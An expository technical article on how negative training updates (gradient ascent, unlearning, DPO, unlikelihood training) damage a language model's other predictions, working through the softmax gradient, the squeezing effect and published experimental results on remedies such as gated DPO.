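# How training a language model against specific outputs damages its other predictions

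## What it means to train a model against an output

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training normally raises the probability of text that the developers want. Often they also want to make a particular output less likely, so they fine-tune the model (train it a little further on a small set of examples) to lower that output's probability. A training step that does this is called a negative update. It usually changes other predictions too, because the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) produce all of them. Unintended changes in those other predictions are called collateral damage, and they range from an odd choice of next word to a model that answers everything with gibberish.

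Most reasons for suppressing an output are practical. Models can reproduce personal details from their training data, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which let people demand deletion. The paper also cites memorised novels, which raise copyright problems, and answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) aims to remove insults, invented facts, and informal language where readers expect formal writing.

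### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens. A common word is usually a single token and a rare one breaks into parts; the textbook chapter *Tokenizers* splits "unforeseen" into un + fore + seen. For each token k in its vocabulary the model computes a score z(k), called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

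*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. A token's probability can therefore fall because its own logit fell or because another token's logit rose.

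During training the model gets a real text and, at each position, a loss of −log p(target), where the target is the token that actually comes next. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is near zero when the model gives the target a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Substituting the softmax formula gives

loss = log Σ exp(z(j)) − z(target).

The derivative of the first term with respect to z(k) is p(k). The second term contributes −1 at the target and nothing elsewhere. So the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where p is the predicted distribution and e is a list of zeros with a one at the target token. If the target is "the", the gradient is 0.44 for "all", −0.67 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for "the"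 and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities.

Gradient ascent is fine-tuning that maximises this loss on unwanted text instead of minimising it. The update is the same except that its sign is reversed, so "the" now goes down and the other three go up. According to Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the intuition is that the original training lowered the loss on that text, so raising the loss should roughly undo that training.

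Gradient descent on a text slows as its loss nears zero, but gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The push on the unwanted token's logit has size 1 − p(unwanted), which is 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.99 and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01. Yang (2025) objects in *CE-U* that the push is therefore weakest where the model is most confident and strongest where little is left to suppress. This imbalance contributes to collapse, the stage at which a model's general ability falls towards zero.

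### What a clean removal would look like

To call something damage one needs a picture of the undamaged result. For a single unwanted token there is a natural one. Set its probability to zero and scale up the rest in proportion:

p(k) / (1 − p(unwanted)) for every other token k.

This is the renormalised distribution. Lowering the unwanted token's logit alone is enough to reach it, since the gaps between the other logits, and hence the ratios between their probabilities, stay as they were. (Full removal means a logit of minus infinity. *Unilogit* (2025) settles for less: it changes the one logit just enough to bring the token down to one divided by the vocabulary size.)

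| Word | Probability before | Change in logit under gradient ascent on "the", per unit of learning rate | Renormalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | +0.44 | 0.66 |
| the | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| your | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.22 |
| that | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.12 |

In the third column, the three remaining logits rise by unequal amounts. "All" gains more than "your", so the ratio between them changes. This change is larger when the unwanted token was already unlikely, and researchers then call it the squeezing effect.

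A more formal argument also leads to the renormalised distribution. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi define a minimal update as the new distribution q that gives the unwanted tokens zero probability and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original p. They measure closeness by the KL divergence Σ q(k) log(q(k)/p(k)), the average log-ratio between the two. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) had used the same criterion for more general constraints. For any q that avoids the unwanted tokens, the divergence from p equals the divergence from the renormalised distribution plus a constant, −log(1 − p(unwanted)). The divergence from the renormalised distribution is zero only when q equals it, so the renormalised distribution is the unique minimum. Conditioning the original model on not producing the unwanted tokens gives the same distribution.

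Gradient ascent has no such target. As Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi point out, its objective scores only the unwanted token, so a model that moves all the freed probability to one word does just as well as a model that spreads it sensibly. They tested the effect on T5, a 220-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned to summarise news articles. An automatic check flagged invented facts in about 21% of its summaries. Training with the negated loss on the flagged tokens and the ordinary loss on all others cut that to 3.1%, but the count of repeated words in the output rose from 76 to 1,297. When they changed only the treatment of the flagged tokens, aiming at the renormalised distribution instead, the rate was 3.7% and the count of repeats was 99. This still did not keep the rest of the text unchanged. Only 7% of the new summaries matched the old ones word for word, although about four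 in five of the old ones had contained no flagged facts.

It also matters which model supplies the target. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi compute the target from the reference model, which is the model before suppression training, and hold it fixed. Yang recomputes it from the current model at every step, which avoids keeping a second model in memory. The update to the logits is then exactly the gradient ascent update multiplied by p(unwanted)/(1 − p(unwanted)). This factor shrinks the update as the unwanted token becomes unlikely, as Yang intended, but it doesn't change the update's direction. The probability of "all" therefore still rises relative to that of "your", and nothing later reverses the change.

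### When knowledge has to go

The renormalised distribution is the right standard for suppressing a word, but not for suppressing a fact. Suppose a model must stop revealing that somebody is a physician. If developers suppress the token "physician", the next most likely token is probably "doctor", which would then receive most of the probability. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes this objection to gradient ascent, assuming that ascent shifts all the other logits evenly. The p − e formula shows that it does not, but the objection does apply to the renormalised distribution, which keeps the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities constant.

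If a model has memorised a phone number, renormalising gives the true next digit a probability of zero. The absence of that digit from the model's outputs is then a clue to the number. A model that had never seen the number would instead give each digit a probability of about one in ten.

That second model is the usual standard for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data. The data to remove is the forget set, and the text on which behaviour should stay the same is the retain set. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict version of the standard, in which the unlearned weights must follow the same distribution as retrained weights over the randomness of training. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Nobody retrains a large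 model for each deletion request, so in practice the retrained model is available only in experiments small enough for retraining to be feasible.

As Xu and colleagues observe, a request to remove a fact or a capability may not correspond to any identifiable set of documents, because the model may have learned it from records that nobody can list. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore aim simply to erase as much of the target as possible.

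What counts as collateral damage depends on the standard of comparison. Retraining without a text will also change some predictions about related text, and if the retrained model is the standard, those changes are correct. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore counts a loss on other examples as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it.

### How an update reaches other text

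Training a model against an output can damage its predictions for other tokens at the same position, in contexts similar to the one in the forget set, and in unrelated text. Softmax alone is enough to change the probabilities of the other tokens at the same position. Any other damage comes from shared weights, and a short calculation predicts its direction.

Write g(F) for the gradient of the forget-set loss with respect to the weights, and g(D) for the gradient of the loss on some other text D. A gradient ascent step with learning rate η adds η·g(F) to the weights. To first order, the loss on D then changes by

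change in loss on D ≈ +η · (g(F) · g(D)),

the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. If they point the same way the product is positive, the loss on D rises, and the step has done harm. If they are at right angles D is roughly unaffected. For an ordinary descent step the formula carries a minus sign, and gradients that agree are good news, since learning one text then helps with the other. So whatever made two texts support each other in training makes the suppression of one hurt the other.

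The rule works in both directions. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that when the gradients for the retain and forget sets point in similar directions, a descent step meant to repair the retain set also lowers the loss on the forget set and restores some of what the ascent removed. Wang and colleagues use the dot product as a diagnostic called the G-effect. They take the gradient of the objective that training minimises, so a negative value indicates harm. In a gradient ascent run on Llama-2-7B, the G-effect became negative on a similar scale for text to be kept and text to be erased.

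By the chain rule, each gradient is the output error p − e passed back through the network, so the dot product of two gradients is large when both errors are sizeable and the two sets of logits depend on the same weights in similar ways. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses this decomposition and illustrates it with handwritten digits. One step of training on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for similar-looking pictures of other digits, but barely changed the predictions for dissimilar ones.

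Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the rule on invented authors, some of whose details a model had memorised. They ran gradient ascent on memorised answers about 20 of these authors, and after 60 steps the average probability of the correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When they added answers the model had never seen to the forget set, the requested memorised answers were suppressed about as much as before (0.292 against 0.312), but the answers about other authors fell to 0.412. This extra damage was expected from the dot products, because the never-seen answers' gradients overlapped far more with those of the retain set. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any specific memory for the update to target. The p − e formula suggests a second reason, which is that an answer the model never learned starts out unlikely,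 so the update pushes it down at nearly full strength from the first step.

The rule describes one small step, so Kim and colleagues use it for the sign and ordering of effects and do not expect it to track a whole training run. In their own figures, for example, the retained answers barely moved during the first 12 steps, from 0.995 to 0.991, but dropped to 0.888 over the next 12.

Over full training runs, the damage shrinks with distance from the forget set but does not disappear. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B with 100 different forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose 5.20-fold on the forget sets, 3.80-fold on other passages from the same subject area and 2.42-fold on passages from different areas. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6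 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, so it fell nearly as much for unrelated passages as for related ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern when distance is measured between the model's internal representations, with retained examples closer to the forget set damaged more.

### Scoring both sides

It is easy to suppress unwanted answers by training a model to reply "I don't know" to every question, but the model then also fails the questions it should answer. Researchers therefore report both forgetting and general ability. They measure forgetting by, for instance, the probability of the unwanted answers, the word overlap between the model's answers and the originals, or the distance between the model's outputs and a retrained model's outputs on the forget set. They measure general ability, often called model utility, by accuracy on the retain set, on general knowledge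 or on standard examinations.

The second number is less trustworthy than the first because it depends on which questions are tested. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on common benchmarks stayed high even after unlearning had corrupted knowledge close to the forget set. Damage of that size can go unnoticed in an average over thousands of unrelated questions.

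## Where the probability goes after a single step

When a negative update lowers one token's probability, the total probability of the other tokens must rise by the same amount. Ren and Sutherland worked out that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability, and that it often gains more than the first token lost, because the rest lose probability too. They named this the squeezing effect. It requires only a softmax and a negative update, so an example with four tokens is enough to show it.

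### One step, worked by hand

Ren and Sutherland analyse a stripped-down model. A frozen network turns the prompt into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training changes only the last layer, which turns the features into logits. One gradient ascent step against token n then follows the p − e rule exactly, lowering the logit of n by η(1 − p(n)) and raising that of every other token k by ηp(k). The step size η is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature list. After the softmax, the ratio between any two of the other tokens, i and j, becomes

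p′(i) / p′(j) = (p(i) / p(j)) · exp(η(p(i) − p(j))).

If token i was more likely than token j before the step, the exponential is greater than one, so the ratio of i's probability to j's increases. In the renormalised distribution, that ratio would be unchanged.

This example uses four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The step size is η = 1, far larger than in real training, to make the effect visible.

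| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After one step against D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Renormalised without D | 0.707 | 0.202 | 0.091 | 0 |
| After one step against A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Renormalised without A | 0 | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by only 0.008, but A's rises by 0.103. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step was not meant to suppress and which renormalising would have raised slightly. B loses almost a third of its probability and C loses more than a third.

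The step against A does much less harm. B, C and D all gain probability, as they should, and the only error is that their shares of the gain are slightly off. If they had split the freed probability in proportion to their earlier probabilities, they would be at 0.270, 0.121 and 0.013.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the earlier paper and gives an intuition for why a step against D raises A. D's probability also falls when the softmax denominator grows, and the denominator grows fastest when the largest logit rises. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for negative updates in reinforcement learning.

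### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this model, a step of any size lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises the probability of the most likely other token.

The paper describes three more effects as trends, without a general proof. Likely tokens tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. The squeeze gets stronger as the distribution becomes more concentrated on a few tokens, and in the extreme case every token except the most likely one loses probability. The squeeze is also stronger when the penalised token was unlikely to begin with.

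A first-order expansion of the softmax accounts for all three. For a small step, token k gains probability only if

p(k) > Σ p(j)² − p(n), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The sum of squared probabilities measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to one when one token has nearly all the probability, and it equals one divided by the vocabulary size when all tokens are equally likely. A concentrated distribution therefore sets a high threshold that another token's probability must exceed for that token to gain, and a small p(n) lowers this threshold only slightly. In the example, the sum is 0.538. For the step against D, the threshold is 0.528, and only A's probability exceeds it. For the step against A, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains.

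Ren and Sutherland ran the same comparison with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, a step against one of them spread the freed probability evenly among the others. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. A step against class 11, the likeliest, mostly raised classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. A step of the same size against class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

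Repeating the step does more damage, because each step concentrates the distribution and shrinks p(n). Two further steps against D raise A to 0.949 and leave B at 0.038 and C at 0.013. Training against a likely token only delays this. After four steps against A, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.082, 0.778, 0.131 and 0.009. By then A has become unlikely, and probability is moving from C and D to B.

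### From one prompt to another

So far the prompt has stayed the same. To follow the effect elsewhere, Ren and Sutherland split the influence of a training example u on the prediction for another example o into three factors. For one ordinary descent step,

change in the log-probabilities for o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

The loss residual G(u) is the output error p − e for u. The kernel similarity K(o, u) measures how strongly the logits for o and u depend on the same weights, and therefore how much of that error carries over to o. A(o) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, and depends only on the model's current prediction for o.

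In these terms, squeezing starts in G(u), which pushes the most likely alternatives hardest, and K spreads it to similar prompts. Each token in a response contributes one such term. The sum stays manageable because training conditions each prediction on the earlier tokens of the given response rather than on text the model generates.

The argument also assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly on a small network for handwritten digits. The kernel is too large to compute for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on its size.

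### Direct preference optimisation

They tested the theory on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler way to train models on human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one that a judge preferred (the chosen response, y⁺) and one that the judge liked less (the rejected response, y⁻). The loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]).

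Here π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The expression in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much further apart the two responses are than in the reference model.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it still decreases if the log-likelihood of the chosen response falls by 10 and that of the rejected response falls by 20.

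DPO's gradient combines a descent step on the chosen response with an ascent step on the rejected one. Both steps are scaled by β(1 − a), where a is σ(β · margin). Once the model separates a pair well, a approaches one and both steps shrink. Plain gradient ascent has no such factor to shrink its steps.

In the common "off-policy" form of DPO, people or other models wrote the responses beforehand. The model being trained may assign low probability to both responses in a pair, and squeezing should be worst when a negative update targets unlikely text. In "on-policy" variants, the model generates the responses itself, so they start out more probable.

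### Tracking the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and shuffled words during training.

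The margin between the chosen and rejected responses grew, as intended, but the probability of both fell, with at most a brief rise first for the chosen one. Rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, although neither appeared in the training data. This fits the idea that raising or lowering the probability of a response does the same to similar text. The probability of the shuffled words also fell quickly, though they resemble neither response.

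To find where the probability had gone, they gave the model the true preceding words at each position in the chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the token it ranked first. The sum over positions, which they call the log-likelihood of the greedy response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the training data). For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses had raised the log-likelihood of those responses from −130 to −90.

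This is good evidence that the predictions became more concentrated, but weaker evidence about any particular text. As Ren points out, the top-ranked tokens need not form a fluent sentence, because each is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the previous top-ranked tokens. Each measurement also uses whichever token ranks highest at that point, so the top token at the end may differ from the one at the start.

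A second test varied the amount of ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. More fine-tuning on chosen responses concentrates a model's predictions, so the squeeze during DPO should be stronger. The probabilities of the tracked responses did fall faster in DPO after ten epochs of fine-tuning than after one, at the same learning rate.

Ren and Sutherland also suggest that squeezing explains why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO. If probability concentrates on the top token at each step, the model is more likely to loop through the same high-probability phrases. The thesis includes examples of such output, including a reply that thanks the user over and over, but the experiments do not isolate squeezing as the cause.

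### Raising the rejected responses first

If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, one remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before training against them. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected responses for two epochs, then ran DPO. They compared this model with one whose fine-tuning had used only the chosen responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo (the "ChatGPT" judge) and Claude 3 Haiku picked the more helpful answer to each of 1,000 test questions.

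| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The extra training taught the model worse answers, so as expected it hurt slightly before DPO. It helped after DPO, although the size of the improvement differed between the two judges. The log-likelihoods also moved in the predicted direction. The greedy response's log-likelihood dropped at the start of DPO, when many rejected tokens were now top choices, and those of the other responses declined more slowly than they did without the extra training.

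However, the win rates don't show whether the remedy reduces repetition, because Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate answers from the comparison. Ren read sample outputs and reports that the remedy reduces such answers "to some extent". The thesis also warns against using the method when the rejected responses contain dangerous or sensitive material, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned in the first stage.

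A later test of the remedy on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, reported in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026), was less favourable. The remedy did not help the chosen response, which training is supposed to favour. That response's log-likelihood fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under plain DPO. The remedy did reduce the collateral damage by about a quarter, with the log-likelihood of unrelated responses falling by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

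### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Another approach reduces the negative update when the rejected response is already improbable, without changing the starting model. DPO's own scaling factor, a, does not do this reliably because it depends on the margin rather than the response's probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shrinks too late. A rejected response can be very unlikely while a is still between 0.8 and 0.99, so the update is still large enough to matter. The paper's method, designed for models that describe images, multiplies the rejected term by a weight that shrinks as the response's average log-probability per token falls. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 89.6 with the full method and 84.9 with plain DPO. The full method also changes the earlier fine-tuning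 stage, so the difference cannot be attributed to the weight alone.

Mouiche and Bahi use almost the same device for text. Their gradient-gated DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio in the loss by

g = σ(α(s − τ)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. The gate g is near one while s is well above the threshold τ and shrinks as s drops below it. The constant α sets how abrupt the change is. With their defaults, τ = 0.10 and α = 50, the gate can cut the rejected term to 0.7% of its normal strength. A second version replaces the average with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger it. With τ lowered to 0.005, that version never goes below 44%.

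The following changes in log-likelihood are for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, measured from the model before preference training. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO. IPO trains towards a fixed, finite margin, and Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each response towards a fixed target.

| Method | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 |
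| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | −3.9 |

The gate nearly eliminates the damage to unrelated responses. It also reduces the margin from 14.5 under plain DPO to between about 8.5 and 8.9, though much of the plain DPO margin came from pushing the rejected response down by 26.

These results fit the squeezing account, but they also fit other explanations. A gate inside the loss also slows the growth of the margin, so DPO's updates shrink later and keep pushing the chosen response's probability up strongly. Mouiche and Bahi describe this second effect, which could explain part of the gain. Cal-DPO does almost as well without checking whether a response is unlikely. Stopping the downward push at some point may matter more than the exact rule for stopping it.

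The evidence on the quality of the resulting text is limited. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare answers to 30 prompts, and the gated models won between 52% and 69% of the comparisons, depending on the model, method and judge. With so few prompts, win rates near 52% are hard to distinguish from chance.

Luo, Deng and colleagues change the optimiser instead in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They show that under a negative update the residual p − e grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient after slightly shifting the weights, which adds a correction for curvature. With the right sign, the correction slows both the rise of the likeliest alternative and the fall of the penalised token. In a three-class example, the wrong sign made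 the squeeze worse, consistent with the theory.

Applying the shift to the output layer alone added 2 to 3% to training time. With the shift, GPT-5-mini preferred Pythia-2.8B's answers on Anthropic-HH to the dataset's chosen responses 60.5% of the time, up from 56.4%. A shift a hundred times larger erased that gain. Luo and colleagues also tracked probabilities directly in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. The method raised the probabilities of the chosen responses and kept those of the most confident responses from growing.

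### What the logits alone leave out

The four-token example contains a negative update and nothing else, whereas DPO pairs every negative update with a positive one. If both act on the same context with equal strength, the logits change by

η(p − e(rejected)) − η(p − e(chosen)) = η(e(chosen) − e(rejected)).

The two p terms cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls, and the other logits don't change. The remaining tokens therefore keep the same probability ratios to one another, and no squeezing occurs.

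This cancellation lasts only until the first token where the two responses differ. After that, training lowers the probability of each rejected token in a context that the chosen response does not share. Ren tested whether squeezing survives when contexts differ, using a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one and random positive and negative training sequences of equal length. Training on the positive sequences alone flattened the predictions, because different contexts pulled up different tokens. Training on both made the predictions more concentrated. Squeezing can therefore build up over a sequence even though it cancels where the contexts match.

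The same argument could explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. Its own positive updates raise its probability, but each of the thousands of other pairs lowers it slightly, and Ren proposes that these small decreases eventually outweigh the increases. The log-likelihood curves are consistent with this explanation, but they do not measure the separate contributions.

Treating the features as frozen is the larger simplification. In a real network, the negative update also changes the layers that produce the features, and the preferred response can lose probability because the model represents it much like the rejected one. Likelihood displacement is any fall in the preferred response's probability, and squeezing is one possible cause of it, although Luo and colleagues treat the two as the same phenomenon.

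The derivation concerns an unlikely token, but the experiments select unlikely responses. A 100-token response with a log-likelihood of −120 sounds very improbable, yet its tokens have a geometric mean probability of about 0.30. Most of them may be ordinary choices, with the squeezing confined to a few positions. This is why the gate has a percentile version.

The amount of damage varies widely in practice. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs on Anthropic-HH, plain DPO lowered the chosen response by 11.9 on Pythia-410M and 6.2 on Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B. Training also hardly pushed down LLaMA-7B's rejected responses, which fell by just 0.9, compared with 26.4 for Pythia-410M, so these runs do not show that LLaMA-7B resists squeezing.

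## Training against repetition

Language models of the GPT-2 generation, around 2019, often repeated the same words over and over. One model, asked to continue a sentence about the languages in a song's lyrics, alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" for a while and then repeated "Portuguese" until the text ended. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this repetition with a method called unlikelihood training. Like gradient ascent, it lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, but it uses a different loss. It did comparatively little harm to the model's other predictions.

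Loops are common under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. In Welleck and colleagues' baseline model, 44% of the four-word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Choosing at random among the more likely tokens cut the figure to 1.5% without retraining. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) later studied why models get stuck in loops in *Learning to Break the Loop*. When they fed a model the same sentence twice, over 90% of the sentence's tokens had a higher probability the second time, and further repeats raised the probabilities further.

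### A penalty that fades

At each position in a training text, Welleck and colleagues list the negative candidates, which are all the tokens that have already appeared, except the one that actually comes next. The loss at that position is

−log p(target) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), with the sum running over all candidates c.

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the unlikelihood penalty, weighted by α. The penalty approaches zero as the candidate's probability approaches zero, so unlike gradient ascent, it has a natural stopping point.

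The gradient for a single candidate c takes two steps. The derivative of −log(1 − p(c)) with respect to p(c) is 1/(1 − p(c)). The derivative of p(c) with respect to the logits is p(c)(e − p), where e now has its one at c. Multiplying them and moving against the result changes the logits by

η · [p(c) / (1 − p(c))] · (p − e).

This is the gradient ascent step η(p − e) multiplied by p(c)/(1 − p(c)).

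| Probability of the candidate | Factor | Fall in its logit, gradient ascent | Fall in its logit, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

(The falls are per unit of learning rate, with α = 1.)

Gradient ascent lowers the candidate's logit by 1 − p(c), and the unlikelihood penalty lowers it by p(c), so they push equally hard when p(c) is one half. Above that, the unlikelihood penalty pushes harder, because −log(1 − p) becomes very steep as p nears one. Below it, the penalty's push shrinks toward zero as the token becomes less likely. The step has the same direction as in gradient ascent, so it still raises the most likely alternative most, but penalizing an unlikely token now distorts the other predictions very little. In the earlier four-token example, one gradient ascent step against D, the least likely token, raised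 A from 0.70 to 0.803. An unlikelihood step of the same size raises it only to 0.701.

The likelihood term also helps by steering the freed probability towards the correct next word. With α = 1 and one candidate, the combined step lowers the logits of all words other than the target and the candidate when p(c) is below one half, and raises them when it is above. The correct word gains probability in both cases, because its logit rises for every value of p(c) and, with α = 1, rises more than any other token's. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argue in *Straight to the Gradient* that training would instead push the correct word down when p(c) is above one half, because the gradient at the target grows as the target becomes more likely, and a less likely target would make it smaller. This argument fails because gradient descent follows the gradient and does not minimise its size.

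Penalizing several candidates at once causes a more real problem. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that each penalty raises the logits of all other tokens, including the other candidates. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The second one's own penalty lowers its logit by 0.1, but the penalty on the first raises it by 0.15, so the logit rises overall even though the training was supposed to suppress that token.

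Welleck and colleagues also devised a sequence-level version, which penalizes repetition in the model's own writing. The model reads 50 words of an article and writes the next 100 by greedy decoding. The penalty then applies to each word that belongs to a repeated four-word sequence. Training randomly mixes these updates with ordinary ones in equal proportion.

### Results of the original experiments

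The main experiments trained a 16-layer network on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Xu and colleagues put the network's size at 750 million parameters. Welleck and colleagues applied the token-level penalty throughout training, for up to 150,000 updates, and the sequence-level penalty afterwards, in 1,500 updates of fine-tuning. The table gives results on held-out articles. Its figures for repeated sequences come from text generated with greedy decoding.

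| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Top prediction is a recent word | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 62.7% | 25.64 | 39.5% |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 57.7% | 26.91 | 39.0% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 60.9% | 25.42 | 39.9% |
| Both | 5.8% | 55.9% | 26.72 | 39.5% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 48.7% | – | – |

The token-level penalty raised perplexity by 5% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. With both penalties, perplexity rose by 4% and accuracy did not change. The sequence-level penalty alone slightly improved both measures, though about half of its updates were ordinary training that the baseline did not get.

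Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and picked the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the baseline in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty to the baseline in 17 of 30, which could easily be chance. They still preferred human text to the best model's output in 46 of 72.

A second experiment, on a pre-trained GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, gave less favourable results. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikitext-103 lowered perplexity from 20.75 to 15.82, while fine-tuning with the sequence-level penalty lowered it only to 18.49. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty made perplexity 17% worse and reduced accuracy from 46.4% to 44.4%. It cut repeated four-word sequences from 46% to 4%, but the share of next-word predictions that wrongly repeated recent words rose slightly, from 30.5% to 31.7%. Welleck and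 colleagues describe language modelling quality as maintained, which is true only relative to the model before fine-tuning.

### When the repeated word is right

In the human text that Welleck and colleagues examined, 49% of words had already occurred within the previous 128. Names and function words such as "the" and "of" recur. The token-level penalty does not apply to a repeated word where it is the correct next word, but it lowers that word's probability everywhere else. A model cannot always distinguish the two kinds of position, so the penalty also lowers the probability of some correct repeats.

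A short calculation gives the size of this bias. Take a type of context in which one earlier word comes next with frequency q and no other earlier word is plausible. If the model gives that word probability p, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

−q log p − (1 + α)(1 − q) log(1 − p),

and it is smallest when

p / (1 − p) = [1 / (1 + α)] · q / (1 − q).

With α = 1, the penalty halves the odds of a repeated word. A repeated word that is right half the time gets a probability of 33%, and one right 90% of the time gets 82%. Longer training would not correct this, because the distorted probabilities minimise the loss. But the distortion is limited, whereas under gradient ascent the optimal probability for the word is always zero.

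The baseline's top predictions were recent words 63% of the time, compared with 49% for human-written words, but this gap is weak evidence that the baseline needed such a correction. If an earlier word were right in 60% of cases in every context, a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would rank it first every time, and all of its top predictions would be repeats. By contrast, human writers repeat four-word sequences so seldom that a penalty on those repeats rarely affects correct text. This fits the first experiment, where the sequence-level version did little damage.

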